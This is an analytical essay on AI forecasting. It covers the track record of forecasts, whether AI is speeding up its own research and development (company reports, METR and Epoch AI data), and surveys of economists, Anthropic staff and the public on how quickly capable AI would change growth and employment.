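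The outcomes are also correlated. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave each of the four AI outcomes a probability 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. If the superforecasters' four errors came from a single mistake about the speed of progress, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1, which should change few people's minds.

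Most of the AI questions scored so far are about benchmarks, because benchmarks produce clear numbers quickly. A high score on RE-Bench doesn't mean that AI can do research in a company, since the benchmark's tasks are well defined and give fast feedback. The record on wider effects is short. Forecasters underestimated revenue and AI use at work, overestimated public concern, and correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment so far.

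Many of the people scoring the forecasts also had a stake in the results. Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so a finding that almost everyone underestimated AI supports his earlier article. He also reports his own failures, including a forecast on mathematics that he calls "woefully off". The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, Lifland and Kokotajlo grade theirs, and Epoch AI wrote its analysis with the project behind *AI 2027*. These forecasters' scores are public and easy to check, but they also chose which of their statements to count as predictions.

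Extrapolating recent trends has the best record for forecasting AI capabilities about a year ahead. In the 2022 tournament, neither individuals nor the median forecast beat simple extrapolation, though only a few of the 38 questions were about AI. LEAP's experts would have done better on time horizons if they had used the rate since 2023. AI Digest's respondents were close on most benchmarks, and Epoch AI thinks their forecast for Cybench was too low partly because some of them didn't extrapolate. Extrapolation can still be far off within a year, as the SWE-bench Verified result and the growth in revenue show.

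The evidence about which people to trust is weaker. People who follow AI closely have recently done better on AI questions than superforecasters with a general record. But respondents to AI Digest's survey who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later, so accurate forecasts for the next year don't seem to depend on expecting it soon. LEAP's panellists also disagree more within groups than between them. The median expert expected a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 33% in 2030, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%.

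The record barely helps in choosing between predicted AGI dates. The institute found almost no correlation between how accurate tournament participants were on short-term questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the experts will score better than the superforecasters, but both groups will score badly.

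## Whether AI will speed up its own development

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates depend on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves it. Most other forecasts leave this loop out. People who extend a trend in test scores, for example, assume the trend will hold. Researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys may have such a loop in mind when they name a year, but the year alone doesn't show whether they do. Some economists include automated research in their growth models, but they use these models to explore what could happen, not to predict when.

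### How the loop could work

Human researchers are scarce and take decades to train. Once an AI system can do their work, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. Each improvement in the software lets the same chips run more copies, which can then look for further improvements.

Suppose AI does all of a company's research and takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its software. The company can then run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and the first five take 37 in total. If each takes three times as much work as the one before, the second takes 18 months, the third takes 27, and the first five take 158. Progress speeds up only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the work needed for each doubling.

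How quickly progress gets harder varies a lot between fields. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) includes the history of the search for the smallest exponent that describes how the work of multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) grows with their size. Researchers cut the exponent from 2.8074 to 2.3755 between 1969 and 1990, but the six improvements since 2010 have together lowered it by only 0.0024. By contrast, software improvements to the chess program Stockfish have added an average of about 50 rating points a year since 2013.

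### Limits on the loop

AI researchers mostly test ideas by training models, which takes chips, but the example above counts only the thinking. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to run, AI that did everything else instantly would only double the project's speed. The AIs doing the research would also need chips, leaving fewer for experiments.

In Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says that everyone in the industry is short of computing power and wishes they had twice what they had planned for. Google's supply today depends on what he ordered in 2024, so a sudden gain in research ability this year couldn't bring more chips for some time. Pichai also thinks some scarcity is good for research because it pushes people towards more efficient algorithms. It might likewise push AI researchers to design smaller and better experiments.

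An improvement to one part of a system also produces a smaller improvement in the whole. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. OpenAI got a larger gain from GPT-5.6 Sol, which made text generation more than 15% more efficient by training a small helper model.

Some parts of research may also be much harder to automate than others. The AI researchers whom Owen (2024) interviewed for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D* thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and correctly expected automation in the near term to focus on coding. The main uncertainty now is whether AI can also choose which experiments to run, and sceptics and believers can disagree about this even when they look at the same coding statistics. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026),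 a report on a workshop at Georgetown University, describes both the view that automated research could bring rapid acceleration and the view that it could be a mundane extension of the tools researchers have always used.

### What forecasters say when asked directly

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters. All the experts had some experience of forecasting AI trends, and five of them had research experience or an advanced degree in a relevant subject. The researchers asked participants to estimate the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would make as much progress as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

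The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one and its algorithms need half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Because no single benchmark can compare a weak model with a much stronger one, the definition relies on an imaginary panel of experts who judge the models' economic value.

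This is a very demanding test. Suppose that in the earlier period computing power grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, so that effective compute grew about 11-fold a year. To fit six such years into two, effective compute would have to grow about 1,260-fold a year. If computing power still grew 3.6-fold, algorithms would have to become 350 times as efficient each year, or about 8.5 doublings instead of 1.6. A threefold speed-up overall would therefore require more than a fivefold speed-up in algorithms. Respondents considered faster growth in physical computing power unlikely, and expected any acceleration to come mostly from improvements made after a model's initial training.

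| Assumption | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

METR concluded that seeing AI succeed at month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement. The two groups' forecasts converge under that assumption, but only because the superforecasters changed theirs. The experts' median rose by half a point, so they either already expected such results or thought the results would reveal little about acceleration. The experts changed their forecasts much more when asked to assume that a panel of specialists agreed AI could replace human researchers. They then thought a threefold speed-up more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Neither group thought it would be very informative if AI beat people at the day-long tasks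 in RE-Bench, since many already expected this by 2027.

The groups were much further apart on consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in one year. The median expert gave each at least an 18% chance, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold speed-up did not close the gap. In their written explanations, the experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split. With so few people, one changed answer could move a median noticeably, and METR calls the results only suggestive.

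In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute put questions about AI research to its much larger standing panel, LEAP, which includes experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute designed this fourth wave of questions to gather views on whether AI-driven research could cause an explosion in AI's abilities, but the questions it highlighted cover signs of an explosion rather than the pace of progress itself.

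| Question | Starting point | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the top AI companies per employee | $14.2 million in late 2025 | $20 million in 2030, $32 million in 2040 |
| Share of big technology firms' new hires with at most a year's experience | 7% | 7.8% in 2040 |
| Capacity of very large data centres | 36 gigawatts in 2024 | 92 gigawatts in 2030 |
| Three companies with at most five employees each worth $10 billion | none | even odds by the end of 2032 |

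None of these answers suggests that the median expert expects an explosion. The forecast is for value per employee to grow about 7% a year to 2030 and 5% a year after that, although a company whose AI did its research could grow without hiring. But some panellists thought that AI agents would raise revenue without extra staff, and others thought that share prices were in a bubble, so a modest forecast might come from someone who expects both. Low junior hiring is just as ambiguous, because some panellists attributed it to AI and others to the wider economy.

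The data centre forecast was close to the middle of the International Energy Agency's range of 62 to 108 gigawatts. Superforecasters expected 86 gigawatts and the public 83. Panellists therefore expected a large and fairly predictable expansion of data centre capacity, which might limit automated research. By the following spring, the institute found that experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's overall impact.

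### What the companies report

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* stated that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that people remained involved in the parts that AI was automating. "End-to-end" means the whole process, from an idea to a better model. According to a Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the company based its assessment on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists and on an internal index built from 92 tests.

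AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's working code. But agents produced only 11.9% of proposed code changes entirely on their own in September, up from 7.5% in April. People contributed to the rest, and they still chose research directions, designed experiments and worked out why training runs went wrong. Argon could solve about half the tasks in an internal test.

The internal index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterward, which is 30% faster. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only about six months of data, that is weak evidence that the pace hadn't changed. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra investment and computing power.

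In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that he often couldn't tell what Google DeepMind's test results meant. He also observed that AI companies increasingly run a range of tests and then judge the overall picture, which works only if they want to find problems. Google DeepMind has some reason not to find that a model could speed up AI research, because it adds safeguards when a model nears one of its danger thresholds. Argon's model card lists the thresholds for AI research as not reached. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, estimates a roughly 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of them by the end of 2027.

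Six weeks after the Argon report, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, instead emphasised recursive self-improvement, calling it a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) adds that he credited it with faster development and better performance, and that he still considered human oversight essential.

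The two positions may be compatible. Google DeepMind released more Gemini 4 models after Argon, and AI's contribution may have grown in the meantime. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing help with many separate steps, which would not necessarily speed up progress overall. But he gave no figures in either account, and he was explaining why his company was catching up with its rivals. The October finding has more evidence behind it, though still not much.

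Google's leaders also use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to mean different things. In Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*, co-founder Sergey Brin says the company is starting to get onto the "RSI treadmill", since researchers and the current model work together on the next one. Pichai says in the same month that Google is "pretty far from the end state of RSI", meaning a loop that runs without people. For an October report, the firm Gladstone AI interviewed researchers from companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and most expected self-improvement within three to twelve months, though in Brin's sense it has already begun.

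An investment motive may encourage use of the looser meaning. 鲍 reported in August, in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*, that Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, had called self-improvement the core reason for the industry's spending on data centres. Sekhon meant a model that can redesign itself independently, and he admitted that current technology was far from this. At the same conference, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected such a model in 2027 or 2028.

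OpenAI's main disclosure is its September announcement of an AI research intern, which still works under human direction. Anthropic has published more about the effect on its staff. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its production systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Engineers were adding about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated that AI quadrupled their output. Anthropic acknowledged that these figures probably overstate the gain.

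Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI development are smaller when they measure something closer to overall progress. Anthropic's staff estimated that they got four times as much done while producing eight times as much code. After METR's investigation in November, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. The fourfold and 1.7 figures are consistent if AI makes about 55% of the research process four times as fast and doesn't affect the rest. In that case, even if AI did the 55% instantly, research would go only 2.2 times as fast as it would without AI. To speed research up more, AI would have to shorten the remaining 45%, which probably includes waiting for chips and deciding what to try.

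Anthropic's agents have done some of that remaining work. The company gave them an open AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had made modest progress on it in about a week, and the agents came close to solving it in 800 hours of combined work. People had chosen the problem, and the agents used roughly ten times as many working hours as the researchers. But agents can work in parallel, so they need not take longer to finish.

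Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They say that leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that it is hard to predict how much this will accelerate progress. They also want the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace, so the statement isn't simply advertising.

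### Has progress already sped up?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In December 2025 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year since then. In September 2026 it estimated a rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Feedback can't explain much of the speed-up in 2024, because AI wrote very little of the companies' code at the time. Epoch AI noted that the speed-up coincided with the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. More computing power is another explanation. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months.

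Between 2024 and September 2026 the index rose at a steady rate, while Claude went from writing a few per cent of Anthropic's code to more than 80%. If automated coding had greatly sped up progress, the rate should have risen. It may have stayed steady because AI's help made up for ideas getting harder to find. The index also follows the best model from any company, so one company can speed up without much effect on it. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was five points above the previous record and also above the earlier trend. It is too early to tell whether the trend has changed.

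Public research shows a similar pattern. In August METR examined seven long-running records of algorithmic efficiency, including those for the chess engine Stockfish and a contest to train a small language model fastest, and found no clear acceleration in any of them. Contestants in the language model contest had credited AI with five improvements, which made up a fairly small share of the total gain. The pattern in software security was very different. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026.

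METR offers several explanations for the contrast, including that people have spent far more money using AI to find vulnerabilities. Secrecy could matter more for AI research, since companies have little reason to publish an algorithm that makes their models cheaper to train. Anthropic also restricts how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps develop frontier models, so outsiders can't fully use it to improve on the public records.

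### A measurement that would settle it

A company could test whether AI is speeding up its own development by tracking how long its researchers take to halve the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability. It would have to keep the number of chips available for experiments constant, because more chips could also shorten the halving time. If the halving time fell from six months to four, then to less than three, as AI took on more of the research, that would show a strong feedback loop. If it fell from six months to four and stayed there, AI would have given research a one-time boost. A speed-up of 1.7 times in one period is consistent with either pattern.

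A comparison group would show how much of any speed-up came from AI. The company could randomly assign researchers to two teams with equal numbers of chips, then give one team its newest models and the other its models from a year earlier. METR had no such comparison, so it had to guess AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration. Staff estimates are a poor substitute. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, but people may still misjudge how much they help.

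The trial would need to last at least a year to cover several halvings. The company would have to accept slower work from one team while its rivals used their best models, and show the results to an outside evaluator without the redactions that Anthropic made to METR's report.

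## Whether capable AI changes the economy quickly

Faster AI research would bring capable systems sooner, but firms would still have to adopt them before output or employment changed much. The survey by Karger and colleagues separates beliefs about how capable AI will become from beliefs about what capable AI would do to the economy.

### Forecasts with and without rapid progress

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. It took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited finished it. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and just two came from the group of famous economists that includes Nobel prize winners. Reweighting the answers by experience and location changed little,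 but it can't correct for interest in the subject, and economists who think AI is unimportant are unlikely to spend eight hours on a survey about it.

Participants forecast the American economy first with no assumption about AI, then for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. These three scenarios are essentially the same as those used by LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel. In the slow scenario, AI is mainly a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all freelance software jobs that take a person five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid one, AI beats people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including the work of paralegals, clerks and customer service agents, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, and Karger and colleagues reminded participants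 that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay its use.

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%. In each cell below, the first figure is the group's median forecast with no assumption about AI, and the second is its median if progress is rapid.

| Group | Annual growth, 2025–2029 | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | Adults in the labour force, 2050 |
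|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% → 3.3% | 2.5% → 3.5% | 58.3% → 55.0% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 2.5% → 3.7% | 3.0% → 5.3% | 60.0% → 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% → 3.7% | 2.5% → 4.0% | 58.2% → 54.6% |
| General public | 2.4% → 3.5% | 2.8% → 4.5% | 60.0% → 57.7% |

The economists forecast 2.5% growth for the next few years. That is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, but only slightly above the 2.4% of the past five years. The economists made this forecast even though they thought moderate or rapid AI progress was more likely than not.

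The labour force figure is the share of adults who are working or looking for work, which was 62% in February 2026. Much of the fall by 2050 would happen anyway as the population ages. Economists expect 59.2% if AI progress is slow and 4.2 points less if it is rapid. That difference is about 11 million people out of 270 million adults, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. As with other conditional forecasts, the difference isn't a clean estimate of AI's effect.

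The near-term growth forecast is modest partly because it covers 2025 to 2029, while the rapid scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030. Most of that growth would therefore come before the technology was fully developed. The forecast for 2045 to 2049 is harder to explain. By then firms would have had at least fourteen years to adopt AI that beats people at most tasks, and the median economist still expects only 3.5% growth. Slow adoption could explain this only if AI spread about as slowly as electricity did. Economists also mentioned trade wars, climate change, falling immigration, shortages of energy and chips, and the chance that mass job losses would cause unrest. Fewer people would also be working, which would hold down growth even though economists expect output per worker to grow by 4% a year.

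One extra percentage point of annual growth would make the economy 25% larger by 2050, at $54.7 trillion under rapid progress compared with $43.7 trillion on the economists' ordinary forecast. None of the groups forecast growth near the roughly 30% a year that some writers on explosive growth discuss.

### What the economists disagree about

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about AI, not economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts (their average squared distance from the mean).

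In an invented example, two economists agree that growth will be 2% a year if AI progress isn't rapid. The first gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 3% growth if it happens. The second gives it a 20% chance and expects 6%.

The calculation first pools the two economists' views, giving a 15% average chance of rapid progress. Expected growth in that case is 5%, rather than the simple average of 4.5%, because the second economist thinks rapid progress is twice as likely as the first does, so her forecast gets twice the weight.

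Giving both economists the pooled growth figures of 5% and 2%, while keeping their own probabilities, measures how much they disagree about AI. The first economist's forecast becomes 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3%, and the second's becomes 2.6%. Each is 0.15 percentage points from the midpoint, so the variance of the two forecasts is 0.15², or 0.0225.

The economists' disagreement about the economy is measured using only the rapid case. There, the first economist's forecast is 2 points below the pooled 5%, and the second's is 1 point above it. With the second counting double, the variance is (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2. Multiplying this by the rapid case's 15% chance gives 0.3, which is 13 times as large as their disagreement about AI.

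Real forecasters are also unsure of their own answers, so Karger and colleagues asked for a low, middle and high estimate and counted each person's own uncertainty separately. The results for economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030 were:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
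| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely each scenario is | 0.3% |

For the size of the labour force in 2050, the share of the variance due to disagreement about effects rises to 39.7%, while the share due to disagreement about the scenarios is still only 0.2%.

Forecasts also vary more within the groups than between them. Under rapid AI progress, the four groups' median forecasts for growth up to 2030 range from 3.3% to 3.7%, while the middle half of economists' forecasts ranges from 2.9% to 4.5%. Despite their similar median forecasts, the public and economists differ on policy, with 57.1% of the public wanting the government to guarantee everyone a job, compared with 13.7% of economists.

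LEAP ran a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and the results support the finding that economists' beliefs about how likely rapid AI progress is are separate from their beliefs about how much growth it would bring. LEAP's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice as high as in the main survey, but expected slightly less growth if it happened, 3.0% compared with 3.3%.

The result is weaker than it first looks, because about two-thirds of the 16.1% comes from the slow and moderate scenarios, which Karger and colleagues combined. Economists who disagree about growth under slow AI progress may be disagreeing about tariffs or birth rates. The remaining 5.6% comes from disagreement about the rapid scenario, and it is still far more than 0.3%.

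The method also makes disagreement about AI look unimportant whenever people expect AI to have modest effects. If both economists in the example expected 20% growth under rapid progress, their different probabilities of rapid progress would produce forecasts of 3.8% and 5.6%. The variance would be 0.81, 36 times as much as before. The finding that capabilities hardly matter applies to people who think even very capable AI would add only about a percentage point to growth, while the date of AI's arrival matters a great deal for anyone who expects explosive growth.

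The scenarios also stop in 2030. Two economists who assume rapid progress by then may picture very different AI in 2045, and this is counted as disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may also interpret the same scenario differently, with one imagining AI that just qualifies as rapid progress and another imagining something far beyond it. They doubt that this had much effect, because the respondents whose written explanations departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

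### Anthropic's survey of its staff and the public

Anthropic's researchers reached a conclusion closer to Cunningham's. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff to mostly the same questions. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed the public in August 2026, and Anthropic polled its staff internally.

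According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, about a quarter of both Anthropic staff and the public think AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study as a skilled professional would. About 90% of staff and 38% of the public expect it to be able to do so in 2027. Staff expect AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while American workers expect 28%.

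Sacher and colleagues found that among both staff and the public, people who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong in the two groups. They conclude that the groups differ far more about what AI will be able to do than about how those capabilities would affect jobs.

The public sample has some weaknesses. PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, explains that 12% to 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and that the analysis left those answers out. Staff had no such option, though they could skip questions. The public sample also came from people who had signed up for online surveys. But most results barely changed when Morning Consult asked another 7,613 adults in September. The largest change was a rise from 39% to 44% in the share who expect AI to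 be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

Sacher and colleagues also calculated the annual growth that each person's answers imply. The medians for 2030 were 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. At 17.1% a year, an economy would grow tenfold in less than 15 years. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss double-digit growth in the next decade, using nearly the same example of a tenfold rise in 15 years.

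### Whether the two surveys conflict

For Anthropic's survey, researchers asked staff and the public what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it, how much it would do by itself, how much time it would save and how easily displaced workers would find new jobs. They then put everyone's answers into a single economic model. The growth figures of 5.4% and 17.1% come from that model, not from respondents' own forecasts, so they can't reflect any disagreement between staff and the public about how those answers translate into growth.

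When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly for a growth forecast, the median was 2.4% for 2025 to 2029, and 3.5% if AI progress was rapid. The years and samples differ, and growth in 2030 alone could be faster than the average over the previous five years. But people told to assume AI that beats humans at most tasks still gave a lower number than Anthropic's model produced from the public's ordinary expectations. Many people evidently disagree with the model's assumptions about how capable AI affects economic growth.

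The link between jobs and unemployment is better evidence because Anthropic asked about both, but it describes only the average in each group. Two groups can have the same average link while their members disagree widely about it, and most of the disagreement that Karger and colleagues found was within groups.

Anthropic's survey therefore mostly explains why its staff differ from the public, while Karger's explains why economists differ from one another. Neither was designed to explain why Anthropic's staff differ from economists, but their unemployment forecasts allow a rough comparison. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report, most staff expect American unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030. The median economist in the Karger survey expects 6% that year even under rapid progress. Staff may be assuming even faster progress, but in the survey's rapid scenario AI, including robots,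 already outperforms people at most tasks. Much of the gap probably comes from different views of what employers would do with such systems.

Even the difference between staff and the public is only partly about when AI will be capable. PyTorchKR reports that beliefs about time savings contributed most to the gap between 5.4% and 17.1%. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% say that a task suited to AI takes a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Staff have bigger budgets for AI tools and often try unreleased models, but they also work at a company that has reorganised itself around the technology. Their experience is therefore partly evidence about diffusion, and people disagree about whether other firms will come to resemble Anthropic.

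### The argument for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, building products on it, and people adopting those products and reorganising their work around them. New methods may come quickly, but the later stages can go only as fast as people, firms and institutions change. Where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine, developers have to prove that a system is reliable, and regulators and customers take time to accept the proof.

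Electrification is their main example, as it is for many of the economists in the Karger survey. Early adopters replaced a factory's steam engine with one large electric motor, kept the same shafts and belts to carry power to the machines, and gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor, so managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of around the power source. This change required new buildings, new skills and managers who thought differently, and it took decades.

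The economists expect generative AI to assist with 10.1% of working hours in 2030. If progress is rapid, they expect only 24.2%, even though AI could by then do most tasks as cheaply and reliably as a person. They expect the share to reach 62% in 2050.

Those who expect faster change reply that software needs no new buildings, and that each new model improves the tools a company has already built. Capable AI could also help with its own deployment, for example by connecting old databases and rewriting procedures, whereas electricity could not help factory owners install it. The economy could also change without every established firm reorganising, because new firms built around AI could take their customers.

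Several parts of this reply depend on AI much better than today's. An agent whose work still needs checking adds work for managers before it removes any. New firms can also be slow to win customers in law, banking or health care, where licences and reputation matter. The reply is strongest in industries where the product is digital, such as software and customer support. Those industries should show the effects first.

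### Evidence from 2026

How quickly AI has spread depends on the measure. *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* (McCrory, 2026) reports that one in five American companies uses AI in at least one part of its business, as do two in five in the information sector. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites a 2025 YouGov survey in which 56% of adults had used AI tools but only 28% used them weekly. Todd reported that AI assisted just 5.7% of work at the end of 2025.

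McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, also estimates that the quality-adjusted output of AI systems grew by more than 2,000% in each of 2024 and 2025, a more than 400-fold increase over the two years. If the economy responded in proportion to the amount of AI, the effect would be unmistakable by now. Most of the extra output must be going to uses of little economic value, or to firms that use AI but haven't yet changed anything else.

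Language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Anthropic's data on actual use covers only 33%, according to NDTV's *All Humans Will Become Unemployable*. This gap supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since programmers have fewer obstacles to adopting AI than almost anyone. But AI use has still reached a third of these tasks within a few years, much faster than factories adopted electric motors.

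National productivity figures provide little evidence so far about AI's effect on the economy. Output per worker has grown faster since 2022, but Luck traced most of the increase to firms shedding the surplus staff they had kept during the pandemic. If AI saves workers a quarter of their time on the 5.7% of work it assists, it frees about 1.4% of all working time. Over the three years after ChatGPT's release, that would add less than half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which would be hard to distinguish from the usual variation. Studies of firms can detect smaller effects. Lehman (2026), in *Why AI (Probably) Won't Take Your Job*, cites an analysis of more than 12,000 European firms in which AI raised workers' productivity without affecting employment.

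The jobs data show little disruption overall. IBTimes UK's *'Sugarcoating the Risk'* reports Anthropic economist McCrory's finding that unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 and had not risen faster in the occupations where people most often use Claude to automate tasks. He doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2025 that it could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. Both could be right, since most of that period is still ahead, but their statements suggest that a company's economist and its leader can view the present very differently.

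Workers and employers report small effects too. In a YouGov survey described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3% of 1,250 American workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and three times as many said they had won a promotion or other advancement because of it. Given the sample size, the true share who lost jobs to AI could be from about 2% to 4%, and people may not know why their employer let them go. Lehman cites a survey of 6,000 chief executives in four countries who expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over three years.

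None of these measures would show a firm that stops hiring. A graduate who never gets a first job at a law firm hasn't lost a job, and may take other work or stay in education, so unemployment among lawyers doesn't change. Most of the worrying evidence is about people at this stage of their careers. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* also reports suggestive evidence that firms have slowed their hiring of young people in exposed occupations.

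The cause is still in doubt. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall among young workers, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI. Higher interest rates or a correction after the 2021 hiring boom could produce the same pattern, because technology companies employ many exposed workers and are sensitive to both. Another study that Karger and colleagues cite found that employment in highly exposed American sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there hadn't fallen. Falling demand for workers would normally hold down wages too.

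The data so far fit slow diffusion better, but they would look much the same at the start of a fast change. If AI use doubled every year, it would rise from 6% of work to 12%, 24% and then 48% in three years, and most of its effect on output would come in the third year. Actual growth has been slower. Karger and colleagues give an estimate of 3.35% for 2024, so the share rose about 70% in roughly a year. If that rate lasted, AI would assist with about a quarter of work by the end of 2028, two years earlier than the economists expected even if AI progressed rapidly.

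### What could decide the question by 2030

In *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's economists give some idea of how large the signs would be by comparing each of three scenarios with the same economy without AI. The second row of the table spreads the gain evenly over four years.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy, compared with no AI | 1.6% larger | 8.3% larger | 32.4% larger |
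| Extra growth per year | 0.4 points | 2.0 points | 7.3 points |
| Workers' share of national income (about 60% now) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) adds that people use AI for 4% of tasks in the modest scenario and 12% in the substantial one. In the substantial scenario, wages for knowledge workers, such as programmers and call centre staff, are about the same as they would be without AI. In the extreme scenario, they fall by more than 10%, while pay rises in occupations that AI barely touches. The model doesn't include very capable robots, which helps explain why its results for manual workers differ so much from those of the economists Karger surveyed. If AI progresses rapidly, those economists expect blue-collar jobs to shrink from 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, and white-collar jobs to stay at about 20%.

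Some outside reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment, and some thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Others questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

A gain of 0.4 points a year would be almost impossible to identify in national figures, but a gain of two points would be easy to see. Anton Korinek, one of the model's authors, told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast capabilities, use and productivity are rising. Anthropic's economists warn that a separate shock, such as a recession, could hide the early signs.

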